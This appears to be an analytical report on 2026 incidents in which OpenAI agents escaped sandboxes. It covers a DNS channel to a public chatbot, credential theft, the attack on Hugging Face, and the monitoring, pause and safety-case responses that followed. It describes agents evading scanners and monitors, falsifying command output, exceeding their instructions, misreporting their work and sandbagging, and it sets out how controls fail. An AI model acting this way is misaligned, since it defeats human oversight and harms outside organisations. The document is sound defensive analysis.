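Evidence from the autumn suggests that a shared kernel is a weak boundary. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that in mid-October OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel. They reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote 948 working programs that give an ordinary user administrator rights, for about $1,280 each. OpenAI concluded that a well-resourced attacker with a low-privileged account on a system without the latest patches should count as an administrator. An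 agent in a container on such a machine is in much the same position.

The rule also covers ordinary software that reads what a model produces, because a malicious file can take over the program that opens it. Agents got into Hugging Face this way, through datasets that the company's machines processed.

One set of network rules now applies at the sandbox and a separate set at the cluster, where gateways and independent firewalls enforce it. On 19 July, agents that controlled a host machine could in principle have switched off any rule that the machine enforced. A firewall elsewhere in the cluster would still have filtered the machine's traffic.

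However, a second firewall doesn't help if both allow the same dangerous destination. On 9 July, an agent blocked by OpenAI's outbound controls got out through the registry, which it was allowed to contact. OpenAI therefore forbids high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service. Those that need web pages must use a service that holds stored copies. Other research may fetch live pages only with OpenAI's case-by-case approval. In May, agents had used live web access to create repositories and relay programs on Hugging Face. Stored pages prevent this because the agents' requests never reach the site.

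OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes still need. In July, the agents had used the registry to reach the internet, exchange messages and store a stolen key. Responders removed it from this environment and deleted the private network links to WebCache, the internal web service. Michael Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, went further, telling ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that the package manager, the package cache and even the logging system must sit inside the boundary with no route out. Isolating the logging system is difficult because responders need copies of the logs that an agent inside the boundary can't alter. A one-way connection to a server that accepts only log records would be a reasonable compromise, though it is still a route out.

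Finally, workloads and the services around them should not be able to change their own boundaries. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created load balancers that may have exposed part of the environment to the internet. OpenAI blocked agents from creating such load balancers the next day. It has since reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them. Without this step, the two network controls could fail together, because an agent with the right cloud credential could rewrite both.

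All this slowed OpenAI's research. Straight after the July incident, the company stopped its most capable models from running code in its research clusters. It soon allowed this again in a limited form, then examined the workloads one at a time. The strictest rules apply to its Astra models and to all hacking-related work, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments. OpenAI describes the cost and delay as great but gives no figures. About a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems moved to security work in August, according to one source in a Reuters report relayed by Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

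### How much a second layer adds

Suppose two controls each fail against 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, or 0.25%, of attacks get past both, which is one-twentieth of the share that gets past one control.

Real controls often share weaknesses. Two firewalls may run the same software, or one administrator's password may open both. The engineers who set them up may also have made the same wrong assumption. Let $p$ be the chance that one control fails, and let $\beta$ be the share of its failures that come from a cause which defeats every layer at once. The chance that an attack gets past all $k$ layers is then approximately

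$$P_k = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^k$$

If a tenth of failures share a cause, two layers fail together about 0.7% of the time ($0.005 + 0.045^2 \approx 0.007$). That is nearly three times the rate for layers that fail independently, and most of it comes from the shared cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers fail | Three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
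| 1 in 100 | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| Half | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If an organisation has two layers that share a tenth of their failures, adding a third layer of the same kind would reduce the risk from 0.70% to 0.51%. Removing nine-tenths of the shared causes instead would reduce it to 0.30%. Making the second layer different from the first is therefore usually better than buying a third. Different layers cost more to run, though, because staff have to learn and update two products.

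These figures treat failures as chance events, such as a rule that happens to be missing on the day of an attack, but an adaptive agent chooses what to try. If it finds that both layers trust the same service, it can concentrate on that service, and more of its successful attacks will come from this common cause. The lower rows of the table then describe its attacks better, and in the last row the second layer adds nothing.

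The agent can also work on the layers one at a time. If each attempt on a layer has an independent 5% chance of success, an agent that must get past both layers in the same attempt needs 400 attempts on average. An agent that keeps its access after getting past the first layer needs about 40, or 20 for each layer.

OpenAI argues that agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them at the same time, but this is true only if the agents lose their progress between attempts. In July, the agents kept their progress by creating administrator accounts and leaving notes for later runs. A second layer gives its full benefit only if somebody notices that the first has failed and repairs it, or if the environment resets and nothing survives.

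The 5% and one-tenth figures are invented, and no organisation knows its own values well enough to calculate its risk this way. The formula is more useful as a reason to check what two controls have in common. In September, OpenAI's agents found something that the company's network controls shared.

### The filter failure of 20 September

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting the new security requirements in place. On 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted a chatbot on the public internet.

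According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent had to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned unrelated results, so it tried other search engines directly, but those requests failed. It then guessed which public benchmark the task came from, found the benchmark's questions in the stored copy and searched them for the answer. When that didn't settle the answer, it began testing its network access.

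The web proxy blocked a direct connection to the chatbot, but the environment's name-lookup service, which translates website names into network addresses, could reach the public internet. The agent found a way to exchange short messages with the chatbot through this service. After the chatbot answered a test question correctly, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the agent's task, and four asked for other ways to reach the web.

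The direct harm appears to have been small, but the route was very similar to the one in July, because a sandbox with no internet connection could again contact a service that had one. The lookup service was a covert channel in Lampson's sense, since it was meant for finding addresses and the agent used it to exchange messages. Any graph of what the environment could reach, directly or through other services, should have included the lookup service's connection to the internet.

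OpenAI has since limited lookups to a short list and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. This suggests that neither layer properly covered lookups before. If so, the number of controls on web traffic made no difference, because the agent's messages did not travel as web traffic. In the formula's terms, the common cause was a belief about what counts as internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to carry out, assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

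Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades since July had proved insufficient. California's attorney general also relies on the episode in a lawsuit filed on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

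The design can be defended even though it failed, because its rule against indirect internet access would have prevented the incident if OpenAI had applied it to every service. But applying the rule everywhere requires a complete list of services and their connections, and the agent found what the people who drew up the list had missed. An organisation that copies the design should expect its own list to be incomplete too.

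The training signal did not prevent this behaviour either, although OpenAI says the reward already correctly penalised it. A penalty can make an action rarer over the course of training, but the model has to take the action before it can be penalised. The sandbox must therefore contain the model while training is still correcting it.

The failure also shows a drawback of working offline. A stored copy of the web will always lack some pages, and here a poor search result was enough to make the agent look for a way out. Better search tools and tasks with known solutions would probably have made the attempt less likely.

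### Testing the boundaries again

During the pause that followed, OpenAI had its strongest models try to break out of its offline environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the environments and the tests. Agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate, so they got past every main kind of boundary in the new design.

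They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI repaired what they found, tightened the network rules and resumed training on 1 October. It says that none of the routes to the internet that its agents found was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This assurance is fairly narrow, because it does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

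One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other programs include, so two layers of isolation could share it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could use malicious data to run their own code on affected systems, including some that use Node.js, which runs web software, or Envoy, a proxy. A company might run Node.js inside its sandbox and Envoy as its network filter, and think of them as independent. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. Customers who had installed every available update therefore still had the flaw.

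Even a sound boundary can weaken as people change the systems around it. OpenAI warned in August that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Reuters' sources, as relayed by Mediafax, said researchers frequently altered internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI says it reviews the security of its internal tools periodically. It plans to have its own models test the boundaries continuously, which would at least shorten the time between a bad change and its discovery.

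More frequent tests can't fully secure a training environment, because the model inside is becoming more capable while the boundary is tested with existing models. If a new model improves on its predecessor as much as Astra did on AISI's hardened network, it may break a boundary that its predecessor couldn't. Independent layers therefore matter more in training environments, as does keeping valuable systems out of reach altogether.

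In July, OpenAI's agents shared a registry that had an internet connection. Since October, the company has trained its most capable models without live internet access, in environments that its own agents have attacked and its engineers have repaired. But the public evidence that these environments contain the models comes mainly from OpenAI. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and they had not verified the repairs that OpenAI told them it had made. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo Research, METR and two other groups study its experimental models, source code and monitoring systems, but it can still withhold material.

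### Build runners and package proxies

Few companies train models, but many run agents' code on build runners, the machines that carry out the jobs in a build pipeline. The runners usually get packages through an internal registry, also called a package proxy. GitLab points out that any workload running code behind a list of permitted destinations has the same structure as OpenAI's sandboxes. A company can apply the same principles with five changes, most of which need no new hardware.

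The easiest layer to add is probably a small filter in front of the proxy that accepts download requests and refuses everything else. A build job only needs to download files, not open the administration pages, change the configuration or renew a token. OpenAI's agents became administrators in June through token renewal. With the filter in place, administrators need a separate way in, and an update to the proxy may cause builds to fail until someone adjusts the filter. The filter also can't protect against a flaw in the download function itself, which has to stay open.

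The proxy itself should connect only to the public registries it serves. After September, a company should apply that limit to name lookups as well as web traffic. Packages that download extra files from other sites while they install will stop working. Somebody then has to review each one and either permit the site or keep a copy of the file, which may delay a developer for hours. The proxy should also refuse to forward uploads, because public registries accept packages from anyone with an account.

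Each job should have its own credential, which expires soon after the job should have finished. If the billing-software build from the first section takes 20 minutes, a token might last for 30. On 9 July, agents got OpenAI's rebuilt registry to issue tokens that were valid for a year. Separate tokens also let staff see in the logs which job did what, and cut off one job without stopping the rest. However, no job can start if the service that issues tokens goes down, and an unusually slow job will fail when its token expires.

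The right to download packages should be separate from the right to publish them. The build job gets a token that can only download, and a release job on another runner holds the publishing token. This adds a step to every release, including urgent fixes, and a longer wait if a person has to approve it. Limited permissions were not enough at Cline, where the agent's job shared a cache with the release job. The release job should therefore accept only the finished software, with a hash it can check, and load nothing else from earlier jobs.

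Hiding each job's writes from other jobs is the most expensive change. The company can do this by giving every job a read-only view of a shared set of approved packages, plus private storage that is deleted when the job ends. A separate process, which no build job can control, checks new packages and adds them to the shared set. Without a common cache for new packages, the company downloads the same files repeatedly. If 200 jobs a day each need the same new 50-megabyte package, the company downloads 10 gigabytes a day instead of 50 megabytes until someone approves the package for the shared set.

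A company could avoid this cost by using the download filter alone. The filter would have blocked the directory names that agents used as messages in July, since creating a directory isn't a download. But in an ordinary shared cache, a download also changes what the proxy stores, and another job may be able to detect the change. That risk may be acceptable for jobs that handle nothing secret and run agents of modest ability, but it would be harder to accept when a company is testing agents for hacking skills.

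These changes interact, so a company should test them together. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends having an agent attack the boundary before it starts work, according to ReversingLabs. The agent could try to contact an outside site, publish a package and read another job's files, and each attempt should fail. The test uses computing time and perhaps adds a day's delay whenever the set-up changes, but it also shows staff what an escape attempt looks like in their own logs. The alliance also suggests making agents easy for outsiders to identify, so that an accidental victim knows whom to call, information that Hugging Face lacked for several days.

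### Public guidance and the adaptive agent

Official US material on agents is more general than this. NIST's request for information and the published summary of the responses contain questions and opinions, but no requirements that a company could use to check a build runner or a package proxy.

NIST's notice addresses part of the problem by covering harm from uncompromised models. A control can meet that concern by stopping one forbidden action, but it also needs to hold when the agent tries something else after a refusal, and when a thousand other runs can learn from the result. The UK's main contribution has been evidence for this stricter requirement, from AISI's tests and its account of its own incident.

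The Cloud Security Alliance already tells organisations to presume that agents will go rogue. Tom Findling, chief executive of the security company Conifers, told ReversingLabs to treat every permitted service as a possible way out and to keep reusable credentials out of test environments. Security vendors have an interest in describing the threat as severe. An agent that formats spreadsheets needs less isolation than one that looks for unknown flaws, but agents doing routine work can also get past controls, as one did with OpenAI's filter in September while trying to answer a question about a blog post.

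## Monitoring agents and deciding when to stop them, July to December 2026

When an agent gets out of its sandbox, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and stops it. Many security tools check one action at a time. By July 2026, OpenAI had found this was not enough for a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when the company used the model internally.

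### Acceptable steps, forbidden result

In one task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to get these private solutions from the server that ran the test. A scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then worked around the scanner in a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote in both its reasoning text and its comments to the user that it was doing this to avoid the scanner.

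In another case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published its entry. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

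OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a trajectory-level monitor, which reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions as it develops instead of judging each action alone. In the billing job from the first section, an agent may read a settings file, download a package and start a build, all of which are allowed. A monitor that reviews these steps in order can detect that the agent has stopped working on dates and is collecting credentials. OpenAI's monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a security boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

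To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI already knew about the situations, the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, and OpenAI gave no detection rate.

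The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model started a second coding agent with its permission checks turned off, although it didn't need to. In another, it found that a resource was missing, began logging in to its user's other machines, and tried but failed to log in to other employees' machines. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. The last two did little harm partly because the actions failed, and a monitor that misses a failed attempt could also miss a successful one.

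OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access. The day before, agents in a separate test had taken over one of its research clusters. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack, so its success with the restored access did not show whether agents in those evaluations were contained.

### What each signal shows

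An organisation can monitor an agent using several kinds of record, which differ in what they reveal and how much the agent can influence them.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss | How an agent can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Destinations and amounts of traffic | The purpose of a permitted connection | By communicating through permitted services |
| Identity logs | Which account obtained or used a credential | Which agent used a shared account | By using another party's valid credential |
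| Host sensors | New programs and changed permissions on one machine | Activity elsewhere | By taking control of the machine |
| Decoy credentials | An attempt to use something that no task needs | Any agent that doesn't touch the decoy | By recognising the decoy and avoiding it |
| Tool-call records | Commands and their output | The reason for a command | By falsifying the output |
| Chain of thought | The agent's purpose, often before it acts | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down | By leaving its intentions out |

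The first two signals produced OpenAI's main early alerts, for the port sweep of 27 June and the identity requests of 19 July. Both were correct, but neither showed what the agents were trying to do.

Host sensors add detail about activity inside a machine, and OpenAI is installing more of them. They should send their records to another system immediately, because an agent that controls the machine may be able to change records stored on it. The sensors' credentials also need protection, since agents read some of them on 19 July.

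In July, the agents' chain of thought was by far the most informative signal. Even the agents that falsified their command output discussed the deception openly there. But the signal's value depends on the model continuing to write down what it intends.

The outside records are harder to falsify than an agent's reasoning but reveal less about its motives, so the two work best together. Investigators can use the network log to check whether an agent made a forbidden connection mentioned in its reasoning, and the reasoning may explain a strange connection in the log. OpenAI is setting a common minimum for logs of identities, networks and the systems that manage its clusters. It is also adding automated probes to check regularly that its controls still work.

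### Rare events and false alarms

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

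$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} \approx \frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Staff would need about 84 hours a day to check every alert at five minutes each. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would barely increase the share of alerts that are real, because only 10 of about 1,010 would be. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 111,000.

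The next table compares three ways to reduce the number of false alarms. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Method | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each action alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Judge each run as a whole | 1.8 | 5 | 26% |
| Review each action alert a second time | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Watch a decoy credential | 3 | 0.1 | 97% |

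For the second row, assume that the million actions belong to 5,000 runs of 200 actions each, and that the ten harmful actions fall in two of these runs. With the same error rates, the monitor catches an average of 1.8 of the two bad runs and wrongly flags about five good ones. It raises fewer false alarms because it judges 5,000 runs instead of a million actions.

This works only if the monitor assesses the run as a whole. If it flags any run that contains a suspicious action, it will flag about 18% of harmless runs ($1 - 0.999^{200}$), or roughly 900 a day. Reviewing a sequence can also take longer because the pattern may appear only after many steps, so an organisation still needs to block some single actions immediately, such as deleting a live database.

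A single run can also be too small a unit to monitor. Many of the notes on OpenAI's registry were requests for files, and the attack on Hugging Face combined the work of hundreds of runs. To detect activity spread across runs, a monitor has to group activity by shared system or credential as well as by run. OpenAI plans to require staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between runs.

The third row adds a second, more careful review that keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, which lowers overall detection from 90% to 81%. The calculation assumes that the two reviews make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use similar models.

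OpenAI currently monitors its models in stages, starting with activation classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence. An agent can't edit its internal activity with a command, although training could change what the classifiers detect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads.

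Decoys avoid most false alarms because no legitimate task needs them. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which three of each day's ten harmful actions touch a decoy, and a harmless action touches one every ten days. Almost every alert is then real, but the decoys miss the other seven harmful actions. An agent searching widely for a missing file could also touch a decoy innocently. Decoys are probably less useful once agents can share notes, because an agent that discovers one can warn the rest.

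OpenAI plans to add such tripwires to its research environment, and it also uses decoys to test models. It simulated the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets nearby and no production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, unless Astra recognised some of the decoys.

### From an alert to a stop

An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated the port sweep and let the run continue. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that makes pausing the default response to its most serious alerts.

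OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. It pages them at any hour about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false. If OpenAI meets its notification target, the decision should therefore come within about an hour of detection. Agents averaged about 320 actions an hour on the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, so they could still do a lot in that time.

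Such a rule would have made a difference on 19 July, when the first theft in OpenAI's timeline came 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its model-monitoring system, and the alert that day came from a separate cybersecurity tool. Responders also couldn't have paused the run at first, because they didn't know which test was responsible. The tools OpenAI is building to halt every workload of a given type should help, because responders could stop a whole group before finding the exact source.

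The new default makes sense when a missed attack costs far more than an unnecessary pause. Let $C$ be the cost of an unnecessary pause, and $D$ the damage that a pause would prevent if the alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile on average when the chance $p$ that the alert is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C + D}$$

If a pause costs $100,000 and would prevent $10 million of damage, the threshold is about 1%. An alert with a 5% chance of being real then justifies a pause, even though 19 out of 20 such pauses would be unnecessary. These figures are also invented, and $D$ is hard to estimate. Some of the damage may fall on outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face, so a company that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely.

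Because staff may be asleep or busy, OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as its end goal. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In a statement that The Tribune reproduced, OpenAI said it had improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training in October, but it did not say that shutdown had become fully automatic.

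Automatic shutdown suits tests better than ordinary work, because interrupting a test usually loses only time. An agent that stops halfway through changing a live database could leave it worse than before. Companies that want automatic stops for such work need to break it into steps they can safely interrupt or reverse.

When OpenAI's monitor flags one of Astra's tasks in ChatGPT or Codex, the task may pause until the user reviews the action. Flagged tasks that run through the API stop instead. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Pausing for review is less disruptive than stopping the task, but users tend to accept approval prompts.

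### Whether current monitors would have caught the July attack

OpenAI claims that the monitors it used in late August would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first obtained internal data there early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July. If staff had followed the new rule, they would have paused the run within half an hour and probably prevented the attack.

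The claim is plausible, mainly because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

An attack is easier to detect after investigators have studied it. OpenAI acknowledges that, for its review of past runs, it used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at detecting the behaviours involved. It doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised that week, and staff might not pay much attention to one alert among hundreds.

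The evidence also comes from agents that mostly weren't trying to hide their reasoning. On 3 September, eight days after OpenAI made the claim, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage testers had requested.

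These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks security restrictions less often than Sol does. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI thinks the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model that has to work through a hard problem in writing gives a monitor more to read.

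That argument is weaker if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) covered reports, first published by The Information, that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes its input repeatedly before producing text. This saves computing power, but part of the reasoning no longer appears in natural language, so a monitor that reads everything the model writes can still miss some of the thinking behind an action.

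The claim about July may therefore be true but not apply to newer models. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. For other organisations, network logs, identity logs and decoys become more important as models improve, even though they reveal less about an agent's goals.

### Pausing training and cancelling a release

The people on call can decide to stop a single run, but a decision to stop a company's main research falls to its leaders. OpenAI made several such decisions in the second half of 2026.

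| What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence of safe behaviour first | The run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
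| Training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September | An agent had contacted a public chatbot through a gap in the network rules | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests | OpenAI kept the base model for further training |

The first two pauses were partly precautionary. OpenAI was responding to real damage, but also to preliminary evidence about a model that had not been involved in the attack. When it concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. For other models at least as capable as Sol, it required monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools.

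The September pause came after those controls were in place and was broader, covering internal use of the models as well as training. OpenAI used the time to have its own agents attack the new environments. The pause lasted only 11 days, but the company had something specific to repair and test before restarting, which makes it easier to judge whether a pause has achieved anything.

By contrast, no incident forced the decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

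Both faults matter for containment because responders can't trust an agent that misreports its own actions, as Replit's did, and an agent that widens its own task is more likely to test its boundaries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cancellation was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is still good evidence that tests before release can stop a product. But customers would probably have noticed some of these faults, so the decision was easier than withholding a model they would like.

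Anthropic also paused some work. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the delay was independent of any safety incidents, so it isn't clear evidence that a monitor or test led to a stop.

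In all these cases, the company that stood to lose from a pause also decided when to begin and end it. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind one that doesn't, which gives it a reason to restart early.

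### A safety case before training

On 28 September, eight days after the filter failure, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to justify any frontier reinforcement learning run in structured safety documentation before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of other safety-critical systems, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, already write safety cases.

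A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down until each part rests on evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that agents won't affect anything outside their environment. This could rest on three smaller claims:

- agents can't reach the internet or other internal systems;
- monitors will detect an agent that gets past a boundary;
- staff or software will stop it before it does serious damage.

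Evidence that the sandbox contains the agent might include a list of every service the sandbox can contact and the results of attempts to break out. To show that its monitoring detects attacks, a company needs detection rates on realistic attacks, including those by agents that try to avoid detection. To show that it can stop a run quickly, the company could raise unannounced test alerts and measure how long the run takes to stop.

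Writing down a safety case lets other people challenge its assumptions, but those assumptions can still be wrong. OpenAI's September run had a safety case that wrongly assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. If a case depends on ten independent assumptions and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% ($0.95^{10}$). A good case should therefore explain why the run would still be safe if one of them were wrong.

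Models are harder to test during training than before deployment, because training keeps changing them. In one of the runs behind the Hugging Face attack, agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training progressed. Evidence collected at the start of a run can be out of date before the run ends, so a company would need to repeat its tests at intervals and decide in advance which results would stop the run.

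OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they may not become as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. thezvi commented that full implementation would put developers far ahead of where they were, but might still not be enough.

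### Outside evaluators

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing. Outside evaluators can test the evidence if they have enough access and can publish what they find. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff.

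The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the review. OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expect future reviews to be more open.

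The weaknesses METR reported included flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system itself. METR has not verified that the weaknesses were fixed. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that the system was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models.

Even a good monitor is limited by how much of the traffic it covers. If it catches 90% of the harmful actions in the traffic it monitors, and harmful actions are spread evenly across all traffic, it catches about 68% to 85% of them overall. The share could be lower if harmful actions are more common in unmonitored traffic, as they were in July, when OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the most dangerous tests.

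The estimate describes the system as it was on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Still, without the evaluators, the public would have had no independent figure. OpenAI's review of past activity suggests that earlier monitoring had missed a good deal. The Straits Times reported that by late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

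In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*. Companies worry that evaluators might take their secrets to competitors. That is a good reason to restrict technical details, but a company could still publish its monitoring system's coverage, detection rates and response times without revealing many secrets.

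### The position in December

*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is OpenAI's most recent full account of its safeguards. The company says it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI also says it has introduced safety cases and now tests, during training and before deployment, how easy its models are to monitor.

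These are considerable changes from July, but outsiders can't yet confirm most of them. The public coverage estimate from METR and Redwood Research predates the new system.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before a model passed each agreed threshold. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

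OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious for containment because an agent can become much better at long tasks, and at escaping a sandbox, without predicting text any better. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a shared standards body by early 2027.
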